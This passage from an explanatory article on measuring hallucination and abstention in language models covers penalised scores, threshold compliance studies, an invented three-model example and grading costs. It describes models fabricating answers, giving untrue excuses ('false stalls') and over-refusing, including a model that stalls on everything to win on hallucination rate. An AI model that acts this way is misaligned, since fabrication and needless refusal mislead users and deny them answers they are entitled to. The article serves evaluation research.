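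The ranking also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, but the very small LFM3-1.7B comes third, at 8%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier version of the ranking, the small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, at 44. A model can get a very low hallucination rate by stalling on nearly everything, so the rate means little without the number of right answers.

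### Does a model follow the stated penalty?

A model that stalls more when a prompt states a penalty may be reacting to the wording rather than the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these effects in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models stalled on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they stalled on 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the stall rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models stall slightly less.

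Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, it shouldn't stall at one threshold and then answer at a stricter one, yet one model's decisions showed this inconsistency on up to 40% of the questions. Even when Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

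Training one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds didn't solve the problem. At t = 0.75, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%.

These are small models, and the frontier models in the *Nature* paper did respond to the threshold. But a high stall rate at a single threshold isn't evidence that the penalty affects how often a model stalls. A test that states a penalty should use the same questions at two or more thresholds.

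### Putting the parts together

A penalised score gives a learned mistake and a fabrication the same number of points, and it does the same for honest and false stalls. It also leaves out how much the samples disagree. An evaluation that covers all of these could have five steps:

1. Write the questions in pairs, one answerable and one not, for example from 100 fictional biographies like Tarrow's, with and without the birth year.
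2. Ask each question ten times with a fixed prompt and temperature, and report both. The prompt should permit stalling in the same words every time.
3. Label every sample as right, wrong, an honest stall, a false stall or a fabrication. A lucky guess at a missing year counts as a fabrication and scores as wrong.
4. Report the share of stalls, and compute disagreement only over the committed answers that remain. Also report how many questions had enough committed answers to compare.
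5. Compute the penalised score over both halves of the test at several thresholds.

Models A and B are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all ten of a model's replies to a question get the same label. We also assume that the ten replies to each unanswerable question split 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 among six meanings, which gives both models a semantic entropy of 1.70 nats on every such question. Model C gives the same reply to every question: "The biography does not give his birth year."

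The first table covers the 100 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Disagreement, all replies | Honest stalls | False stalls | Fabrications | Disagreement, committed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.70 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 1.70 (5 questions) |
| B | 1.70 | 7 | 3 | 90 | 1.70 (90 questions) |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | nothing to compare |

The columns for honest stalls and fabrications separate A from B, as does the number of questions in the last column, but neither measure of disagreement does. The entropy in the last column shows that when either model invents a year, its invented years vary between answers, so a user could expose the invention by asking again.

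On this half of the test alone, C looks like the best model. The other half corrects that impression.

| Model | Right | Wrong | False stalls | Accuracy, all 200 questions | Score at t = 0.75, all 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 16 | 40% | 80 − 3 × 9 = 53 |
| B | 90 | 8 | 2 | 45% | 90 − 3 × 98 = −204 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

C's stock reply is true only when the year is missing. B has the highest accuracy because accuracy doesn't penalise its 90 fabrications. The penalised score ranks A first, but it treats A's 16 false stalls as honest. A developer could deduct points for them too, but leaving them in a separate column is probably better, because an untrue excuse might be harmless to a user in one setting and seriously misleading in another.

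### Choosing the threshold

No single value of t suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for a lift. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers.

The choice of penalties can change which model scores highest. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters was right 65.8% of the time when it had to choose one of four options. When it could also abstain, it answered 40.1% of the questions correctly and 16.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 43.8%. The table shows how these results score under each penalty.

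| Threshold t | Must answer | May abstain | Always stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 24.0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −36.8 | −8.2 | 0 |

Each policy ranks first at one of these thresholds, so the choice of threshold largely determines which policy wins. A table of scores at several thresholds is more informative than a score at only one.

Another solution is to average over thresholds. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a family of scores for models that state a confidence, c, with each answer. The model counts as answering at every threshold below c and as stalling at every threshold above it. The evaluator chooses how much weight each threshold gets. If the weight is 2(1 − t), for example, then

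score for a right answer = ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c²

score for a wrong answer = −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c²

A model that wrongly answers 1871 loses 0.81 points if its stated confidence is 0.9, but only 0.01 if its confidence is 0.1. The average score over a test equals accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome.

This works only if the model's stated confidence is meaningful, and good calibration isn't enough by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it answers every question wrongly and gives each answer a confidence of 0%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore recommends reporting the penalised score and the stall rate together with a calibration score for the committed answers.

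### Models that stall too often

A penalty can also push a model towards stalling on questions it could answer. With Moon's "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7 to 9% of the questions at any threshold. For comparison, Moon had the models answer every question and used a separate program to decide which answers to release. The program asked the model whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using answers already marked right or wrong, and released the answer if that probability exceeded t. At t = 0.5, the program released 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right, and scored higher than the models' own choices about when to answer for all 12 versions.

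The program needs marked answers to similar questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, it scored lower at t = 0.75 than stalling on every question would have.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with Qwen3-14B. They trained a second version of the model to judge the first one's answers, using 8,000 marked examples from TriviaQA. With this selector, the system answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. With a simpler confidence filter, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. On NQ-Open, however, the selector did worse than always stalling.

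Neither selector adds to what a model knows, and some caution is justified when a model knows little. A test can show whether a model stalls too often only if it includes questions the model can answer. In the invented example, we can identify A's 16 false stalls only because the year was in the text.

### The price of grading every sample

The design above produces 2,000 replies per model at each threshold. A person labeling one reply per minute would need about 33 hours to label them. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment with four models, even though a language model did the grading and they needed only two answers per question for each version of the prompt.

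Grading identical replies only once saves some of this work. Drawing fewer samples per question saves more, often with little loss of precision. If all ten replies to a question get the same label, as in the example, 1,000 replies contain no more information about the stall rate than 100 replies, one per question. A's rate of 95% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 89 to 98% either way. For the same total number of replies, using more questions with fewer samples each would give a better estimate of how often a model stalls, but a less precise measure of disagreement on each question.

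A simple program costs less to run than a language model as a grader, but it can miss most stalls. Moon tried one that looked for a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. For three of the four model families, it found almost no stalls because the models usually declined without using such a phrase there. On a random set of 240 replies, the program matched the human-checked labels 83.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a language model.

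Even a good grader may not be accurate enough for a high threshold. At t = 0.9, changing one label from "stall" to "wrong" lowers the score by nine points. Moon compared the external program with the "I abstain" line on 500 questions. Relabeling two or three replies per model would have erased the difference at both t = 0.75 and t = 0.9.
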